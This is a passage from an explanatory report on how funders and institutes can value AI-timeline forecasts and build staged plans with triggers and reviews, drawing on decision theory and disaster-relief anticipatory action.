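(Cook gives the last two gains as 18% and 45%.)

The post's summary and discussion contradict each other on which mistake is worse. According to the summary, a funder gains 40% by moving from near certainty in the later forecast to the early one, and 20% by moving the other way. In the discussion, the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in the early forecast. The scores match the discussion, so the summary appears to have the two directions reversed. In this model, a planner who wrongly expects AGI early spends too much too soon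 and has too little left when it arrives.

Cook thought funders in 2022 were spending much less than even the later forecast justified. A funder that became convinced of the early forecast would gain more than the table shows, because its extra money would go to work that others had neglected. A funder that became less convinced of the early forecast would still have had good reason to spend more than funders were spending then, so the better forecast might not have changed its next decision.

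Shifting belief by less than 10 percentage points from one forecast to the other brought little or no gain, and even moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early forecast made very little difference. If a plan is already close to the best one, adjusting it slightly can't improve the result much. A funder should therefore not pay much for research that is likely to move its confidence in a forecast from 50% to 55%.

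The gains in the table are also larger than the expected value of finding out which forecast is right, because a funder gains only if its current forecast is wrong. Suppose a funder is 90% confident in the early forecast and could pay to learn which forecast is right. There is a 10% chance that the later forecast is right, and learning this would raise the score for money by 0.045. The average gain is therefore at most 0.0045, or about 2% of the funder's expected score.

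At even odds, by contrast, learning the answer would be worth up to 10%, because the expected score would rise from at least 0.175 to about 0.193. Cook concludes that work on timelines has the greatest potential for people already convinced of the early forecast. They would gain the most if the research changed their minds, but someone that confident should expect it to confirm what they already believe. As with the outside laboratory, information is worth most to a planner who is close to undecided. Cook acknowledges that using the results requires estimating how far one's beliefs are likely to move.

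The percentages are now out of date. In 2022 the early forecast left a funder about five years, and a median of 2027 now leaves about one. Anyone using the model to set a forecasting budget would first have to rerun it with current forecasts and funds.

### What forecasting costs

*forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post by a forecaster who was once top-ranked on the prediction platform Manifold, estimates that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. It also estimates that effective altruists and members of the related rationalist community have spent thousands of person-years, many of them unpaid, on forecasting.

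Some forecasting takes much less work. An organiser of the yearly survey that Epoch AI analysed said in a comment on the same LessWrong post that they had logged 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition, and guessed that helpers had spent another 20 to 60. Those figures exclude the time of the hundreds of people who answer the survey. The organiser still called the decision to run it "borderline" because its impact was unclear. The survey is meant to show people how fast AI is moving compared with their expectations and to identify good forecasters, not to produce forecasts for particular decisions.

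Forecasting takes up a larger share of the remaining time for people who expect a capability soon. If a safety researcher expects to have three years left and spends three months studying timelines, the remaining work has to become 9% more effective to make up for the lost time. For a researcher who expects to have 15 years left, it has to become only 1.7% more effective.

Waiting for a forecast can also delay a precaution until it is too late to help. Suppose the institute's imperfect forecast takes three months to prepare, a sixth of the 18 months before its own team is ready, and the laboratory's fee stays the same. If a 10% chance of arrival is spread evenly over the 18 months, there is a 1.7% chance that the capability arrives during the wait. The forecast would have predicted 80% of those arrivals, so the delay costs 0.8 × 1.7% × $60 million, or about $0.8 million, a quarter of what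 the forecast would be worth without the delay. At a 30% chance of arrival, the delay would cost $2.4 million, and the director should hire the laboratory at once.

False precision can make a forecast worse than having no forecast. A planner who knows how reliable a forecast is can always ignore it, so its value can't be less than zero. But suppose the chance of arrival is 30% and the director believes that the forecast predicts 80% of arrivals when it predicts only 60%. Following it would cost $9.1 million on average, compared with $6 million for hiring the laboratory regardless of the forecast. A forecaster who reports a chance of 31.4% may encourage this mistake by making a rough judgement look like a measurement.

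Extra precision is often unnecessary. The critical post mocks the idea that moving a market's odds from 57% to 53% improves the world. That correction would make no difference to the institute, because both figures are above its 10% threshold.

### Do forecasts change decisions?

The post's main objection is that people built forecasting platforms first and then looked for problems to solve with them. It cites hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria as results of other work, but finds no case where forecasting demonstrably improved an important decision. It argues that if forecasts were useful, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions instead of paying for more platforms and tools.

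In a comment replying to *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and senior American national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In one public case, participants in a forecasting tournament predicted that most existing AI benchmarks would saturate within a few years. Coefficient Giving later cited the tournament in a call for proposals for better benchmarks, and told the institute that it had played a part in the idea.

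That is a plausible example of a useful forecast, because it concerned something the funder could change and came early enough to act on. But it is only one example, and nobody can say whether Coefficient would have funded the benchmarks anyway. Another commenter objected that forecasts can also influence people to make worse decisions. An economist who works on a prediction platform for social science knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts improve decisions, but was running one.

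The chief executive also argued that forecasting deserves a small share of the billions that governments and philanthropists spend on AI policy. AI safety funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, so a forecast that made this money 1% more effective would be worth $18 million a year. But nobody has measured how much forecasts improve this spending. The critic distrusts such arguments because people are bad at estimating small percentages, and the same objection would apply to an estimate of 0.1% or 5%.

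A better argument for using philanthropic money is that one published forecast can serve many planners, none of whom would pay for it alone. If a forecast costs $1 million and is worth $50,000 to each of 40 organisations, it is worth twice its cost, but no single organisation should buy it. This supports funding forecasts that many organisations need for real decisions, but gives little support to funding another platform for questions nobody needs answered.

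Sarma and colleagues agree that decision-makers have underused forecasts. They also raise an objection to their own position: if planners should prepare for many possible futures, there may be little reason to pay for better predictions of which one will happen. They answer that forecasting helps planners decide what to watch, and that its aim is to make surprises less likely rather than to name the right year. Better indicators show when to reconsider a policy, and better benchmarks help separate real progress from flaws in measurement.

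This is a good answer for planners who can still act when an indicator moves. With six months' warning, the institute can hire the outside laboratory, but it can't recruit a team that takes 18 months to prepare. Sarma and colleagues also go too far when they call the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "of limited operational consequence". That may be true for a government deciding whether to take AI seriously, but an organisation with an 18-month lead time could be late if AGI arrives in 2027 and have more than a year to spare if it arrives in 2030.

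Their most useful advice is to forecast what would happen under different policies. As they point out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given action would change that chance. Suppose an attack would do $100 million of harm, and requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA would cost $5 million. If the rule would cut the chance of an attack from 20% to 10%, it would prevent $10 million of harm on average and be worth adopting. If it would cut the chance only to 19%, it would prevent $1 million on average and not be worth adopting. An official who knew only the 20% figure couldn't tell whether to adopt the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive also finds that forecasts of this kind, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking, are often the most helpful to decision-makers.

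Conditional forecasts are harder to check, however. If the government adopts the screening rule, nobody will learn what would have happened without it. These forecasts can also mislead, because a government is more likely to adopt screening when it already has reason to fear an attack. Forecasters could therefore give a higher chance of an attack with screening than without it, even if screening works. Officials should ask forecasters to estimate how much the rule itself would change the risk and to explain their reasoning.

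Without waiting for AGI, a funder could test whether forecasts affect its decisions. Before commissioning a forecast, it could write down what it would do without one, then compare this with what it does afterwards. If ten forecasts in a row left its grants unchanged, it would have good reason to stop buying them. If some changed its grants, it would still have to find out whether the new grants were better, but it would know which ones to examine.

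## Making plans that hold up when the forecast is wrong

Even the best available forecast can be wrong by several years about when a capability will arrive, so a plan has to work tolerably well whether it arrives early or late. One way to build such a plan is to separate spending that is useful whenever the capability arrives from spending that is useful only for some dates. The planner commits to the always-useful spending now and divides the rest into stages, each with a trigger, an observable event that starts it. The planner also sets dates for reviewing the whole plan.

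### Spending that is useful at any date

Sarma and colleagues think that whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, governments should build technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track AI progress and forums for working with other countries. These investments also remain useful if transformative AI comes from a method nobody uses today. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI will advance quickly, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it won't. Sarma and colleagues want planners to say openly which policies depend on assumptions about how fast AI will advance.

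The division is not exact, because a measure does no good until it is ready. A doctoral programme in AI testing that opens in 2027 will have few graduates by 2030, even though such a programme looks useful at any date. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest forecasts, and they advise starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly. Planners should therefore check how long each measure takes to become effective before calling it useful at any date.

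### Three plans for one laboratory

Suppose an institute is considering a $10 million laboratory where volunteers would use AI to attempt harmless versions of dangerous procedures. (All the numbers are invented.) If the capability being tested arrives early and there is no laboratory, it will cause $100 million of harm that the trials would have prevented. If it arrives late, a laboratory built now will be obsolete by then.

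The institute could also build in stages. It would spend $4 million now on permits, designs and a few staff, and the other $6 million when a trigger is met. In the early case, the laboratory would open some months late, and the delay would allow $15 million of harm.

| Plan | Cost if early | Cost if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
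| Wait | $100 million | Nothing | $90 million |
| Prepare in stages | $25 million | $4 million | $15 million |

If the chance of early arrival is *p*, the average cost in millions of dollars is 4 + 21*p* for the staged plan, 10 for preparing fully and 100*p* for waiting. The staged plan is therefore cheapest when *p* is between about 5% and 29%. At 15%, it costs $7.2 million, compared with $10 million for preparing fully and $15 million for waiting.

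The last column of the table uses a different standard, regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for that arrival date. In the early case, the staged plan costs $25 million and preparing fully would have cost $10 million, so its regret is $15 million. Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparing fully.

The two standards disagree because minimax regret ignores probability. If early arrival has a 15% chance, the staged plan has a 15% chance of a $15 million regret, while preparing fully has an 85% chance of a $10 million regret. Average cost takes these chances into account, but minimax regret compares only the $15 million and the $10 million.

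Minimax regret is still less extreme than the older minimax rule, which picks the plan with the smallest worst cost. The statistician Leonard Savage called the older rule "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951, as quoted in lecture slides from the economics research centre cemmap. Suppose the laboratory cost $90 million and the only alternative was to wait. Under the minimax rule, the institute would build it to avoid a possible $100 million loss, however unlikely. Under minimax regret, it would wait, because building could bring a regret of $90 million and waiting at most $10 million.

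The slides also include Herman Chernoff's 1954 objection that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others looks best. Suppose the institute could rent out the laboratory's site, earning $6 million if the capability arrives late but losing $150 million if it arrives early. Renting has a largest regret of $140 million, so the institute would not choose it. But having the option raises the largest regret of preparing fully from $10 million to $16 million, so the staged plan, whose largest regret is still $15 million, now looks best.

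A planner with only a rough forecast can instead calculate regret over a range of probabilities. Suppose the director is sure only that the chance of early arrival is no more than 50%. Within that range, the staged plan costs at most $4.5 million more on average than the best plan, compared with $10 million more for preparing fully and $40 million more for waiting. The staged plan remains the safest choice by this measure unless the chance could be above 76%. This method seems a better guide than ordinary minimax regret, which gives early arrival the same weight whether its chance is 1% or 90%.

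### Setting a trigger

A trigger has to fire at least one lead time before the capability arrives. The longer the lead time, the earlier it has to fire, and the more can happen afterwards to make it a false alarm. Suppose a measure of dangerous ability doubles every four months, but before each doubling there is a 10% chance that progress stalls for years:

| Time needed to finish the safeguard | Trigger level, as share of dangerous level | Chance of a false alarm |
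|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 10% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 27% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 47% |

A plan should start with its slowest work. If permits and security clearances take the first 12 months of a 24-month project, getting them now lets the planner wait for much stronger evidence before paying for the rest.

A planner who uses triggers doesn't have to forecast when a trigger will fire, but still has to forecast how fast AI will improve afterward.

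False alarms reduce the advantage of preparing in stages. If the laboratory's trigger has a 50% chance of firing needlessly in the late case, the staged plan's average cost in that case rises from $4 million to $7 million. It is then the cheapest plan only when the chance of early arrival is between about 9% and 17%. If the trigger is certain to fire, the institute would do better to build the whole laboratory now.

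Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, present a way to check for this problem before adopting a plan. They studied the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam that protects the Netherlands from storm surges. For each possible trigger value, such as a given rate of sea level rise, their method estimates the chance of acting needlessly and the chance of missing a real change. If no value keeps both chances low, they recommend finding a better indicator or returning to a fixed plan that works in most futures. They add that choosing the value is partly a political matter, because each error harms different people. With AI safeguards, companies would bear much of the cost of acting needlessly, while the public would suffer most of the harm from missing a real change.

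The planner also has to choose what to measure. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* that the most relevant indicator is often the hardest to observe in time. Flood planners care about hundred-year floods, but they would have to watch a river for far too long to learn that such floods had become more common. For the pathogen institute, the equivalent would be counting attacks. Test scores arrive much sooner but are a weaker measure of real danger. Raso and colleagues also warn that indicators which depend on each other give an "illusory sense of confirmation", as three biology tests with similar questions would.

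An indicator can be accurate and still fail to prompt anyone to act. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* therefore includes two less technical criteria: whether a signal will convince people and whether it is connected to the institutions involved. For example, a test result would fail both if only specialists could interpret it and it was sent to an office with no budget.

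### Evidence from disaster relief

Relief agencies already release money based on forecasts. In 2025 they did so 146 times in 54 countries, paying out almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). The United Nations' emergency fund, CERF (2025), reports that it activated its plan for Cuba within four minutes of the forecast for Hurricane Melissa reaching the agreed threshold, releasing $4 million five days before the storm struck.

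Some plans take effect in stages. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* describes a flood plan in Nepal with two triggers. The first releases a small share of the money so that agencies can get ready.

There is good evidence that sending aid quickly helps. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, randomly assigned 438 villages in Nepal and Bangladesh to receive the same cash either within days of the flood's peak or a month or more later. A few weeks after the flood, households that had been paid early were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet, and they were less depressed. Once the other households had been paid, the two groups did about equally well. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The importance of being early*, found that cash sent five days before a flood peak in Bangladesh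 reduced asset losses and still improved welfare three months later.

But the villages in the randomised trial did flood, so the trial did not measure the losses from a false alarm. A false flood alarm still gives cash to poor families, whereas one about an AI capability might leave an institute with an empty laboratory.

Relief agencies also get more practice than AI planners. CERF designs its plans for shocks that come every three to five years. Even so, *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) found in simulations that an agency acting on one seasonal forecast a year might wait more than a decade to be confident that its system was saving money. A sound system can easily start badly by chance. With the 47% false-alarm rate in the table above, the first two alarms would both be false 22% of the time. An AI planner may see only two or three alarms in all, which is too few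 to judge a trigger by its record, so the case for the trigger has to rest on the reasoning behind it.

The World Bank's pandemic insurance shows how a trigger can go wrong. The Bank set it up in 2017 after money was slow to arrive during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan explain in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that it paid only for outbreaks that crossed borders. The 2018 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo stayed almost entirely inside the country, and the insurance paid nothing. COVID-19 did not meet the conditions until 17 April 2020, and the full payment of over $195 million took until the end of September. One condition, on how fast cases were growing, was so complicated that outsiders couldn't easily check it.

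Madhav and colleagues conclude that a trigger should be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. They also warn against designing one around the most recent crisis. The World Bank had kept a separate pool of cash with looser rules, which did pay for the Ebola response in Congo. An AI safety funder could likewise hold some money outside its triggers for dangers it hasn't thought of.

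Triggers also need upkeep. CARE, a relief charity, finds that donors mostly pay to develop these plans and rarely to maintain them through training, stock management and monitoring. An AI institute could easily make the same mistake by paying for a test that sets off a safeguard but not for staff to rerun it on each new model.

### Automatic triggers or reviews

Sarma and colleagues prefer reviews to automatic triggers, partly because past AI milestones led to little policy change. But that history also supports automatic triggers. Governments had mostly not promised to act when AI reached those milestones, so their lack of response may show what happens when they leave the decision until later.

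Financial Protection Forum's *Increasing Commitment* argues that when governments and donors can decide after a disaster who pays for what, short-term politics leads to slow, unreliable help and too little spending on reducing risk. It compares the solution to an independent central bank, which sets interest rates under rules agreed in advance. A review with no deadline is subject to the same short-term pressures, because there is always something more urgent than preparing for a capability that may be years away.

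A planner can combine the two by making cheap steps automatic and giving expensive ones a short review with a default. In the laboratory example, the trigger could release $1 million immediately to book contractors, and the other $5 million after 30 days unless the board votes against it. The board can still respond to a faulty test, but it has to postpone the project openly instead of failing to discuss it. For a binding law that would be hard to repeal, the default should probably be to do nothing until the review is finished.

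### How often to change the plan

Following every new forecast would waste a lot of time. If a research team needs four months to become productive in a new subject and changes subject every year, it loses a third of its time. Each new subject would have to be 50% more valuable than the old one to make up for the lost time.

Stopping a project early can waste most of what it would have achieved. Suppose a three-year study costs $1 million a year and produces its results at the end. After two years, a new forecast lowers the estimated value of those results from $4 million to $2 million. The funder should still finish the study unless the last $1 million would do more than $2 million of good elsewhere. If a funder often cuts grants short, its grantees may also choose only quick projects, and their best staff may look for steadier jobs.

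Because of these costs, a planner shouldn't respond to every change in the forecast. If changing plans would cost the institute $2 million, it should switch from staged to full preparation only when the chance of early arrival passes 38%, up from 29% if the change were free. It should keep its staged plan if the forecast rises from 15% to 25% and falls back. Anthropic's decision to postpone some security projects in favour of others similarly had to bring enough benefit to justify the change. Gan's model also suggests that new information doesn't always justify a change of plan. In the model, a company that chose a constant safety share before knowing how safety research works usually did nearly as well as one that chose with that knowledge.

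Published forecasts have moved by a year or more within a few months, and some of that movement is noise. Averaging the last four quarterly forecasts would halve the noise if their errors were independent. But if the expected date is really moving two months earlier each quarter, the average will be three months too late. Raso and colleagues describe the same trade-off in flood monitoring, and say that detecting a change and adapting to it should not take longer than the change does.

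Infrequent reviews, like infrequent tests, add to the delay before a safeguard works. If the safeguard takes 18 months to build, the delay can reach 30 months with yearly reviews but only 21 with quarterly ones.

A reasonable schedule is therefore to check the triggers every quarter and whenever a major new model appears, but to reconsider staffing and long grants only once a year, unless a trigger fires or the forecast moves far enough to justify the cost of switching. Commitments should also have an end date. CERF usually approves its plans for two years and can then extend them, so agencies know how long they can count on the money and the fund can drop a plan that no longer makes sense.
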